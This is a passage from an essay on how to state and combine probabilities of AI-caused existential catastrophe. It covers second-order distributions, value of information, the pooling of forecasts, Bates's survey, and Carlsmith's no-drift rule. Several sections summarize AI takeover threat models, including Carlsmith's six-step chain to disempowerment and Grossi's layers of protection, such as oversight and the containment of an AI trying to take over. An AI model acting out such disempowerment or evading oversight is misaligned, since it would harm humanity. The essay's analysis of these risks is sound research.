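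Pearl's reply also avoids the regress. Following a suggestion by Bruno de Finetti, he says that people are unsure of a probability when they can think of facts that are fairly likely to be true and would change it substantially. He compares an ordinary coin with one made in the basement of a crooked gambler. He supposes that the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of a bias giving 60% heads, and a 10% chance of a bias giving 40% heads. The probability of heads is 50% for both coins, but only the gambler's coin has a noticeable spread around that figure, with a variance of 0.002. The possible biases and their probabilities determine that variance. No second or third kind of probability is needed, because the 80% and 10% figures are ordinary credences about what the gambler did.

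Under this solution, the spread depends on which facts a person chooses to consider. De Finetti warned that a clever choice can produce any spread around the same credence. Someone who knew the exact speed and position of an ordinary coin as it left the hand could predict each toss, so her probability of heads given those details would always be close to 0 or 1. Pearl tries to limit the choice by excluding facts that are effects of the event. A hidden bell that rings only if the coin lands heads would reveal the result, but learning that the bell exists makes nobody less sure that the probability of heads is 50%. For AI there is no agreed list of facts to consider, so two people with the same beliefs could report different spreads, and a spread is informative only if the speaker says which facts it is based on.

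In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), a chapter of his book on probability theory, the physicist E. T. Jaynes looks for a way for an imaginary reasoning robot to store general conclusions instead of isolated facts. The robot could then answer a question without going back over everything it has ever learned. For a claim A, Jaynes introduces a set of odd propositions, one for each number p between 0 and 1. The proposition A_p means roughly "whatever else you learn, the probability of A is p", or in symbols, P(A | A_p, E) = p for any other evidence E. The robot stores a distribution over these propositions. The mean of the distribution is the robot's current credence in A, and its shape determines how that credence will respond to evidence.

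Very different distributions can have the same mean. *The Ap distribution*, an essay on LessWrong, compares a coin that is certainly fair with one that always lands the same way, though nobody knows which. The distribution for the fair coin is a single spike at 50%, and the distribution for the other coin has half its weight at 0 and half at 100%. Both give a credence of 50% in heads on the next toss, but a single toss would reveal which way the second coin always lands. In an intermediate case, a person starts out thinking every possible bias equally likely, and the rule of succession in Jaynes's title gives her credence in heads as (heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2).

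| What the person knows about the coin | Credence in heads now | Credence after one more toss, if it lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 50% | 50% |
| It landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses | 50% | 50.5% |
| Nothing, and every bias is equally likely | 50% | 66.7% |
| It always lands the same way | 50% | 100% |

Some readers of the LessWrong essay doubted that Jaynes had added anything. Statisticians routinely treat a coin's bias as an unknown with a distribution, and one commenter asked for any case in which A_p led to a different calculation. Another replied that Jaynes extends the idea to claims that don't involve repeated trials, so that a single curve summarizes all the relevant evidence. This commenter added that Jaynes admitted the method might not always work.

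Jaynes's summary can fail for existential risk from AI. Two researchers might both give even odds to a 1% risk and a 39% risk, one because she is unsure how hard the technical problem is, and the other because he is unsure whether governments will cooperate. Their distributions over A_p are identical. If governments then sign an effective treaty, the second researcher's credence will drop toward 1%, while the first researcher's may hardly change. The summary works for coins because every toss is evidence about the same unknown bias. News about AI bears on many different unknowns, so Jaynes's robot would have to remember which of them it was unsure about.

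### Risks that repeat

A second-order distribution matters most clearly when the same unknown affects more than one event. Savage noted that a person can be sure that a penny has a 50% probability of landing heads on the first toss while being convinced that it is a trick penny that always lands the same way. She would bet on the first toss as if the penny were fair. But she should put the probability of two heads in a row at 50%, rather than the 25% that applies to a fair penny.

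The survival of humanity over many centuries has the same structure. Suppose people know that the risk of existential catastrophe is 10% per century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Now suppose that the risk per century is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and that whichever figure is correct applies to every century. The risk in the first century is still 10%. But humanity is certain to survive ten centuries if the risk is 0% and has a 10.7% chance if it is 20%, so the overall chance is about 55%.

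| Centuries | Chance of surviving them all, risk known to be 10% | Chance of surviving them all, risk either 0% or 20% | Risk in the next century after surviving them, risk either 0% or 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 0.2% |

The last column shows why the other two differ. Each century without a catastrophe is evidence for the safe case, so the survivors' credence in a catastrophe in the next century keeps falling, even though the world hasn't become safer. Multiplying the average 90% chance of surviving one century by itself for each further century ignores this learning and underestimates the chance of survival.

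The gap depends on every century having the same unknown risk. If a separate coin toss set each century's risk at either 0% or 20%, surviving the first century would give no evidence about the risk in the second, and the chance of surviving ten centuries would go back to 35%.

Uncertainty about a constant risk can also make the expected future much longer. At a known risk of 10% per century, a catastrophe comes after ten centuries on average. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average wait is 100 centuries in one case and about 5 in the other, so the expected wait is about 53 centuries. Anyone who values the long-term future by its expected length would therefore value it much more under the uncertain risk than under the known one, even though both risks average 10%.

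The assumption of a constant risk fits asteroids better than AI. Paul Christiano expected nearly all of the danger he was estimating to fall within ten years of powerful AI. If he is right, humanity faces something closer to one toss than ten, and his single probability contains most of the information that matters for survival. The spread would still matter if several companies or countries each built such systems, since an error in one widely used safety method could affect all of them.

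### The value of finding out

Even for a single event, the spread matters if people can learn more before they act. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing rather than after.

Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, and can take a precaution that costs 10 units and removes the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20, so the government should take the precaution. It should make the same choice if the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 39%. Now suppose a study could reveal which of these two is correct. At 1%, the government would skip the precaution and have an expected loss of 1. At 39%, it would take the precaution and lose 10. The average loss would be 5.5 instead of 10, so the study is worth up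 to 4.5 units. The study would be worth nothing to a government certain that no research could change its estimate of 20%.

Even when the spread is wide, information is valuable only if the possible answers fall on both sides of the point where the best choice changes, which in this example is 10%. If the risk were either 15% or 39%, the government would take the precaution in both cases, and learning which was correct would save it nothing. Rob Wiblin's remark that his daily decisions would hardly change anywhere between 10% and 90% implies that he would gain little from narrowing the range for those decisions.

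The study's value also depends heavily on its accuracy. In the example with the 1% and 39% cases, if the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, the risk after a reassuring result is 8.6%, just low enough to skip the precaution, and the study's value falls from 4.5 units to 0.7. If it is right only 70% of the time, the risk after a reassuring result is still 12.4%, so the government would take the precaution whatever the study found, and the study is worthless. Much research on AI risk may also be too unreliable to change the decision, because an experiment on today's systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones. Waiting for results also has a downside if the danger grows in the meantime.

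Doctors face a milder version of the problem, as in an example Pearl discusses from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives at a specialist clinic where 10% of the people referred have stomach cancer. The doctor may hold off on an endoscopy, an internal examination with a camera, until she has asked more questions. After asking them, she may go ahead even if her estimate is still 10%, because no further question would change it much. Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer any questions. His refusal removes the benefit of waiting, but it doesn't make the doctor any surer about his condition. A large spread is therefore useful for a decision only if somebody can reduce it.

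The spread can also matter even if nothing more will be learned. Suppose a safety program would cut the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever they are. If the risk is 50%, the program lowers it to about 47.4%, a gain of 2.6 percentage points. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50%, but the program would gain only about 0.1 points in either case, because there is little risk to remove at 1% and the program is far too weak at 99%. Someone deciding whether to fund it would therefore need to know more than the 50% average, even though she is making one decision about one event. Once she had averaged the gain over the two cases, she could again work with a single number.

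If a decision cannot be revisited and the effects of each option depend only on whether the catastrophe happens, "20%, but it could be 1% or 39%" should lead to the same choice as "20%". The longer answer is much more useful to a regulator that reviews a company's license every year, provided the speaker explains what would make the risk 1% rather than 39%. The regulator can then require the tests most likely to distinguish the two cases, and decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the license. Until those results arrive, its best single estimate is still the mean, which can be far above the value the speaker thinks most likely if the distribution is wide and lopsided.

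## Choosing one number from a wide distribution

Suppose a researcher thinks the risk of extinction from AI is 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%, depending on which of five accounts of the technology is right, and she finds the five equally likely. A journalist asks her for one number. The mean of her five values is 12.2%. The median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds is also about 1%. To calculate it, she converts each probability into odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same answer.

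The choice hardly matters when the range is narrow. If her values were 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, the mean and the median would be 10% and the geometric mean of odds would be 9.9%. The averages differ more when the values span orders of magnitude. The mean depends on distances in percentage points, where the step from 10% to 50% is by far the largest on her list, while the geometric mean of odds depends on distances in log-odds, where all four steps are about equally large. The median depends only on the order of the values.

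| Her five values | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| The same, but with the lowest cut to one in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same, but with the highest raised to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |

As with any second-order distribution, her credence in extinction is the mean, which here is 12.2%. Picking the wrong average can reverse a policy, because a government that should take a precaution only if the risk is above 10% would act at 12.2% but not at 1%. However, 82% of the mean comes from the one account with a 50% risk, and her credence would fall to 2.8% if she learned that this account was false.

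### Six steps and 5,000 simulations

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. It put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% once somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said that a figure such as 3% would drastically change its plans. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argued that the best estimate is about 1.6% and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a similar contest run by Open Philanthropy.

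Bates, who has a background in health economics, started from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. The overall risk is the product of the six steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. Bates adapted the steps to the Future Fund's question and surveyed readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Scott Alexander's blog. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

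| Step, given all the steps above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks worth deploying | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
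| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, when asked for directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

All of these figures except the products are geometric means of odds. On these figures, the survey's respondents looked slightly more pessimistic than the Future Fund. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew a random answer for every step, usually from six different people, and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, the headline figure.

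Low answers have an outsized effect on a chain like this. Six steps at 60% give an overall risk of 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the risk falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%. This explains why so many of the simulated risks were small. But with the experts' answers alone, or with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, only 35–40% of the simulated risks were below 3%, so the claim that a low-risk world is more likely than not held only for the full survey.

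### The comparison with aliens

The method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who applied it in 2018 to the Fermi paradox: many estimates imply a galaxy full of civilizations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. Those estimates multiply a series of very uncertain factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew each factor at random from a wide range instead of using one best guess. This can give a large average number of civilizations and also a good chance that there are none. Alexander illustrated the point with a God who flips a coin and makes ten billion civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but it would not be surprising to find none.

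In the alien case, the average number of civilizations is a poor guide to the probability that there are any. Bates's simulations avoid this problem because they produce probabilities directly. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord calculated the chance of an empty galaxy by averaging over all their draws. The equivalent for AI is the mean of the simulated risks, which is 9.7%. Anyone who accepts the simulations as a description of their own uncertainty should use that figure. Their credence cannot be 1.6%, because the 5% of cases with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

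Finding this mean doesn't require a simulation. When the factors in a product vary independently, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so uncertainty about each step does not lower the overall probability. Multiplying the ordinary means of the survey answers also gives 9.7%. With geometric means of odds, however, averaging before multiplying gives 18.7%, while averaging after multiplying gives 1.6%. The large fall in Bates's estimate therefore comes from the order of averaging and multiplying, not from evidence about AI.

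### Correlated steps and real disagreement

Drawing each answer separately assumes that a person's view of one step is unrelated to her view of the next. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%, so their overall risks are one in a million and 94%. Someone who thinks one of them is right, but doesn't know which, should put the risk at 47%. Shuffling their answers mostly creates imaginary people who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, which lowers the mean risk to 2.6%.

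The survey shows a milder version of the same effect. Five respondents gave 14 of the 19 answers below 10%. Keeping each respondent's six answers together, as a commenter requested, nearly doubled the mean.

| How the answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

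Bates accepted that correlation might be roughly halving the result, but considered this tolerable for a quantity that people know only to within an order of magnitude. That defense is fair for the broad picture but weak for a headline figure of 1.6%. A handful of extreme answers affects the result even more. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

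The same people's average estimate also differed tenfold depending on how they were asked. Multiplying each person's six answers and taking the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%, but the same kind of average for their direct estimates of the overall risk is 23.2%. Some may have overestimated the total. Others probably didn't fully assume at each step that all the earlier ones had already happened. That is hard to do, and failing to do it tends to make the later answers too low. The chain also leaves out any other route to catastrophe that a respondent had in mind when giving a direct answer.

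Respondents gave one number per step, so the survey measured how much they disagreed but not how unsure each of them was. Suppose everyone in two groups answers 50%. In the first group, people think the outcome depends on something like a coin toss. In the second, each person gives even odds to a 1% risk and a 99% risk. Bates's simulation would report no spread for either group, although people in the second are deeply uncertain whether the risk is very low or very high. Several respondents said they had two-peaked opinions and no way to enter them.

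The events themselves can also depend on one another. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection: AI never becomes extremely powerful, people ban it, its goals turn out to be safe, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires every layer to fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Grossi points out that the best tools for overseeing AI may themselves be AI, and would be useless if nobody could align it. If half of the methods of oversight depend on aligned AI, the last layer's chance of failing rises to 75% and the overall risk to 9.4%. Also allowing for methods that depend on a ban raises the overall risk to 10.4%.

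These increases depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The original 50% already assumed that alignment had failed, so anyone who had taken this into account would have no reason to cut their estimate again. Grossi shows that different divisions can also lower the risk. Adding a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of, also with a 50% chance of failing, halves the risk to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for putting a number on the unknown stories, and so perhaps none for putting one on the overall risk without assuming something about them. At the very least, a spread based only on the listed steps is too narrow.

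### Pooling many people's judgments

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when the numbers are the considered opinions of several people, each of whom may know something the others don't. One advantage is that the group's combined estimate responds to evidence as a single consistent person's would. Suppose two experts put a risk at 1% and 50%, and both agree that a new finding is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Their geometric mean of odds is 9.1% before the finding and 28.7% after it, whether they pool their opinions first or revise them first. The ordinary mean after the finding is 57.8% if they pool first and 41.9% if they revise first.

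This is no objection to the mean when one person is torn between two accounts. The finding was more likely on the account that gave a 50% risk, so she should now trust that account more and also revise the risk within each account. Doing both gives her a risk of 57.8%. A panel of experts is different because its members may all be partly right, whereas exactly one of her two accounts is true.

Geometric pooling has also done well on ordinary questions. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. A comment on the LessWrong essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests why. In a simulation, experts watched the same evidence accumulate but stopped at different times. Those with extreme forecasts had usually watched longer, so a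 method that gave extreme forecasts more influence did better.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two. The essay also objects that a single unreliable source can move an average of log-odds by any amount, but can't move a mean of many probabilities very much. In the researcher's list, cutting her lowest value to one in a billion divided the geometric mean by ten and left the arithmetic mean at 12.2%.

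No average is right in every case. If two experts start at 50%, gather independent evidence and each arrive at 25%, their combined evidence supports 10%, which is lower than either opinion. If they had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. The best method depends on what starting point and evidence the experts share, and surveys of existential risk seldom establish that. The Metaculus results also only weakly support geometric pooling here, because those questions had resolved, whereas nobody would be left to score forecasts after an existential catastrophe.

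The simplest way to apply geometric pooling to Bates's survey would be to pool the overall risks that the 42 respondents stated, which gives 23.2%. The 1.6% figure instead pools the opinions of thousands of imaginary respondents, so it is hard to defend as either one person's credence or a group's judgment. The wide spread is more useful than the headline figure. Bates recommended spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and singled out the question of whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, the step on which experts and other respondents differed most.

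### The humble cosmologist

Bates worried that a middling average hides a good chance that the world is fairly safe. titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, worries that averaging can turn ignorance into an alarming number. In the essay, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation whose operators will shut it down. He says he has no idea. Pressed for a distribution, he puts 1% on the risk being between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, and 1% on each higher power of ten, up to a risk between 10% and 100%. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰. The journalist calculates the mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

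The arithmetic is correct, and about nine-tenths of the 1 in 230 comes from the top slice. titotal tests the result by imagining a device that would certainly protect humanity from shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Going by the mean, the cosmologist should switch it on, but titotal would never do so. The essay also compares the threat with a dinosaur-killing asteroid, which has about a one in a million chance of striking this century. Astronomers have plenty of evidence about asteroids but none about the operators of a simulation, and a high risk is harder to rule out when there is less evidence.

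The problem is the cosmologist's distribution, which assumes a great deal. Its mean depends on where he chose to start it. Spreading his weight evenly over ten powers of ten would give 1 in 23, and spreading it over a thousand would give 1 in 2,300, although "I have no idea" fits all three distributions equally well. Putting 1% on the top slice is also a substantial claim, because it means a 1 in 100 chance that shutdown is a serious danger. If he would refuse to use the device, he must think that chance is smaller, no more than about 1 in 400, and he should change the distribution. titotal wondered whether Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents ignorance separately from probability, would handle such cases better.

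The same structure is harder to dismiss for AI. In another of titotal's examples, Harriet assigns 5% to a model in which doom is nearly certain, 70% to one in which the risk is 1%, and 25% to one in which it is negligible. Her overall probability is 5.7%, and almost nine-tenths of that comes from the first model. She can truthfully say that she thinks the risk is probably 1% or less, and also that her p(doom) is nearly 6%. Disputing the 5% she assigns to the first model could change her total much more than refining the 1% estimate would.

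### When the argument may be wrong

Arguments for very low risks have a similar weak point. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described it in a paper prompted by assurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. The probability that an argument gives for a catastrophe X is only the probability if the argument is sound. The overall probability also has to cover the case in which it is flawed:

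P(X) = P(sound) × P(X if sound) + P(flawed) × P(X if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. Then

P(X) = 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the argument's estimate. An argument for one in a trillion would leave the total risk almost unchanged if it were just as likely to contain a mistake. Halving the chance of a mistake, for instance by having an independent team check the work, would cut the total risk in half.

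The formula also applies to arguments for high risks. If an argument puts the probability of doom at 95%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and the probability would then be 5%, the overall probability is 68%. Allowing for error moves an estimate toward the one a person would make without the argument, so it raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones.

The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. In the one-in-a-billion example, lowering it from 1% to one in a million would reduce the total from one in 100,000 to about two in a billion. For asteroids, the geological record provides a reasonable figure even if a particular calculation is wrong. AI has no comparable record, so the figure has to come from another argument, which may also be wrong.

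## How far an estimate would move with more evidence

Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses should give a 50% chance of heads on the next one. She might also give a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town she has never heard of. A minute with a search engine would move that answer close to 0% or 100%, while another 10,000 tosses would hardly move her credence about the coin. Her credence about the coin is resilient, which means that she expects it to move little with more evidence or thought.

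Brian Skyrms wrote about "resiliency" in 1977, but the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had described the idea in *The Probability of Induction* (1878). Peirce imagined a large bag of black and white beans, with one bean from it hidden under a thimble. Someone draws beans from the bag, replacing each one before drawing the next, and finds that about half are white. She should think it an even chance that the hidden bean is black, whether she has drawn ten beans or 1,000. But by Peirce's formula, her estimate of the share of white beans would fall within 11 percentage points of the truth half the time after ten draws, and within about one point after 1,000. He concluded that to express a state of belief properly, "not one number but two are requisite": the probability and the amount of knowledge behind it. He thought it made no sense for someone with no knowledge at all to call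 the chance even.

Peirce took probabilities to be frequencies, so his second number measures how accurately somebody has estimated a proportion, and human extinction has no proportion to estimate. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed a version that doesn't need one in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his account, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, and its weight depends on the balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted that he was unsure how important weight was. He returned to the idea in his *General Theory*, where, according to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), he warned against relying heavily on "very uncertain" matters and explained in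 a footnote that he did not mean "very improbable" ones. Philosophers still have no accepted way to measure weight, as Peden (2018) notes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*.

Weight and resilience usually rise together, but not always. Suppose a woman learns that her coin came from the basement of the crooked gambler in Judea Pearl's example. She now knows more about the coin, so her 50% credence in heads has more weight, but it is also less resilient, because a run of heads would now suggest a bias. Conversely, a credence based on very little evidence can be resilient if nothing the person could learn in the time available would change it. A statement about resilience is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says how much time or research she has in mind. Jaynes's distribution over A_p would include all of this information, but few people could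 report a whole distribution.

### Exact numbers with a margin

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, the physician Gregory Lewis proposes that a speaker give her best guess exactly as it stands, however rough, and then say how far she expects it to move. Suppose she puts the chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%. She could add that five more hours of work would probably shift her guess by six points, or give a 95% interval of 0–45% for the median answer of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. She could also attach a standard error to an estimate, as in 37% with a standard error of about ten points. Lewis prefers comparisons with later views or better forecasters when nobody will ever learn the true value, as with a probability of extinction.

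A researcher might say "35%, and I expect another month of study to move my estimate by about 15 points" instead of "10–90%." The listener then has odds for a fair bet and some idea of how much those odds could change.

Lewis argues against rounding off a rough guess or replacing it with a word. In defense of this habit, national security experts often say that precise figures could bias decision makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) observed in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that researchers had rarely tested this claim. Lewis accepts that the motive for vague wording is honest, but such wording introduces ambiguity. "Roughly 10%" may or may not rule out 30%, and people differ widely in what they mean by "unlikely." Rounding a percentage to the nearest ten points also discards one of its two digits, and so half its information in a technical sense, although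 the digit it keeps is the more useful one.

Rounding errors also accumulate in calculations. If a speaker rounds the probability of each step in a six-step argument from 64% to 60%, the overall risk drops from 6.9% to 4.7%. Rounding a final estimate to the nearest ten percentage points turns every risk below 5% into zero, which is a serious mistake when the risk is extinction.

Lewis argues against rounding estimates, even though nobody can reliably tell a 42% chance from a 43% chance. He says that an unreliable sense of the difference can still carry some information, and that rounding would help only if it removed pure noise. Experiments on ordinary forecasts partly support him. Defenders of rounding also say that the gain from precision is too small to matter, because nobody should trust a decision that flips between 10% and 12%. Lewis replies that such a decision calls for more research,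 and that if there is no time for research, the unrounded number is still the better guess. He makes an exception for trivial matters, such as saying you'll be back from the shops in a quarter of an hour.

Readers of the essay raised a harder objection, that a precise figure implies expertise. If a speaker tells a man in a pub that there is a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan, he will take her for an expert, because people don't normally give such a precise figure unless they have the knowledge to support it. He wouldn't assume this if she said "10%". Philosophers of language call this an implicature, something listeners infer from how a person speaks. One reader pointed out that Lewis's format includes a warning about how much the number could change with more evidence, but wondered whether the exact figure would still stick in the listener's mind.

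Lewis replied that listeners will fix on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the more accurate one. He was happy to say "roughly 12%" and to describe loosely how far the estimate was likely to move, as long as the description included some kind of number. He also conceded that a rounder figure may sometimes convey the speaker's view better to a particular audience. His reply works best in writing, where the qualification stays next to the estimate. Journalists often drop qualifications, as they did with Roman Yampolskiy's timeframe. In an interview, "about 10%, and a week's work could take me to 5% or 20%" is almost as accurate as "roughly 12%" and less likely to sound like a measurement.

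### Why a credence cannot be expected to drift

A person can expect her estimate to move a long way, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% today but thinks that, averaged over everything she might learn, her estimate a year from now will be 20%. By the law of total probability, her estimate should already be 20%. If she keeps it at 5%, she will sell for 5 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens, even though she expects the ticket to be worth 20 cents to her next year.

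Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose six-step argument Bates adapted, applies this rule to AI in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He noticed that people who weren't worried about AI became much more worried when a better model came out, even if they had expected it to be better. In one of his examples, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote, will be "scary smart." Beforehand, she puts the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then she tries the model, finds it scary, and raises her estimate to 50%. If she could have foreseen that reaction and would have trusted it, her earlier overall estimate should have been 42%. The inconsistency could also cost her money. She would have agreed in advance to sell a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, at a price of $30, if the model turned out scary smart. When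 the time comes to sell, she thinks the ticket is worth $50.

The direction of the next change can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election will almost certainly become slightly surer after opening the newspaper. The 1% chance of a drop to zero balances the 99% chance of a one-point rise. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, with an example closer to his subject. A boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall would be big enough to kill everyone aboard, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will pass a sign saying so. They have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise their estimate of the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one, which would lower it to zero.

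A person who thinks that very advanced AI will probably arrive, and that humanity will probably survive it, can likewise expect to become more worried as it gets closer, but she should expect the increase to be modest. If the passengers see no sign and their estimate jumps to 50%, either they have learned something else about the waterfall or their original estimate of 8% was wrong.

The rule also limits the chance of a large change. Suppose someone at 5% gives a probability *c* to holding a credence of 50% or more at some later date. Those futures contribute at least 0.5 × *c* to her average later credence, and the other futures can't contribute less than zero. The average has to be 5%, so

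0.5 × *c* ≤ 0.05, and therefore *c* ≤ 0.10.

Someone whose credence is now 5% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to later holding 50% or more. The same limit applies to the chance that her credence ever reaches 50%, even if it later falls, because the limit would still hold if she stopped updating the first time she got there. In general, the chance that a credence will grow to *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*.

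| Credence now | Highest chance of later holding 10% or more | Highest chance of later holding 50% or more | Highest chance of later holding 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 20% | already there | 40% | 22% |

These are maximums, which a person reaches only if every other future takes her estimate to zero. If she is now at 5% and the other futures would leave her at 2%, she can give at most a 6.25% chance to reaching 50%. The same limit applies in reverse to people who are nearly sure of doom, so someone at 95% can give at most a 10% chance to later being at 50% or less.

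Some common hedges break this rule. A speaker who says "1%, but I could easily end up at 50%" contradicts herself unless "easily" means a chance of 2% or less. Lewis's own example, a guess of 37% that might "go up or down by a factor of 2", also breaks the rule if doubling and halving are equally likely, because the average later estimate would then be 46%. Halving has to be twice as likely as doubling to keep the average at 37%.

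Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if such systems arrived, he would put the risk at only about 8%. He soon realized that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have given such a large increase less than a 50% chance. He is willing to say that he was simply wrong, though he may have received surprising evidence in between.

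He doesn't think people should keep an old estimate for the sake of consistency. The rule concerns what a person expects now, so it gives her no reason to stay close to a number she now thinks is mistaken. It also covers only the changes she would endorse. A woman who is afraid of flying may know that her estimate of the risk of a crash will shoot up once she is on the plane, but this is no reason to raise it beforehand.

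### Changes of mind and changes of mood

People's estimates sometimes move without new evidence. When Paul Christiano published his probabilities in April 2023, he warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes this was because he had considered new evidence, but normally it was because the numbers were an imprecise measure of a belief that changes from day to day. He advised readers to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures."

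People can tell noise from learning by asking themselves what estimate they expect to give tomorrow. Someone who моved from 50% to 66% because of new evidence should expect to stay at 66% on average, but if she is at 66% because of her mood, she expects to drift back toward 50% even if she learns nothing. In that case, by the no-drift rule, 66% is not her best estimate, and she should report her usual average. One of Christiano's readers similarly suggested giving the mean of the daily numbers or the range they usually cover.

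A range of 33–66% that comes from daily variation is a poor guide to how far new evidence would move the estimate. One person might say 50% every day for a year and then go to 90% after a single alarming experiment. Another person's answers might vary every day even though no evidence she could obtain would shift her average. Averaging answers over many days reduces this noise but doesn't supply missing evidence. A different reader asked Christiano a question that would separate noise from missing evidence: how far would his probabilities move if he had a superforecaster's skill, reviewed all the public information and thought very hard?

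Noise can be hard to tell apart from learning. Carlsmith also has good days and bad days, and Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so different arguments stand out on different days. If she is right, the daily swings reflect real considerations, and averaging them is a crude way to take all the arguments into account. The average could still be wrong if vivid arguments come to mind more often than they should.

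### Reporting confidence separately

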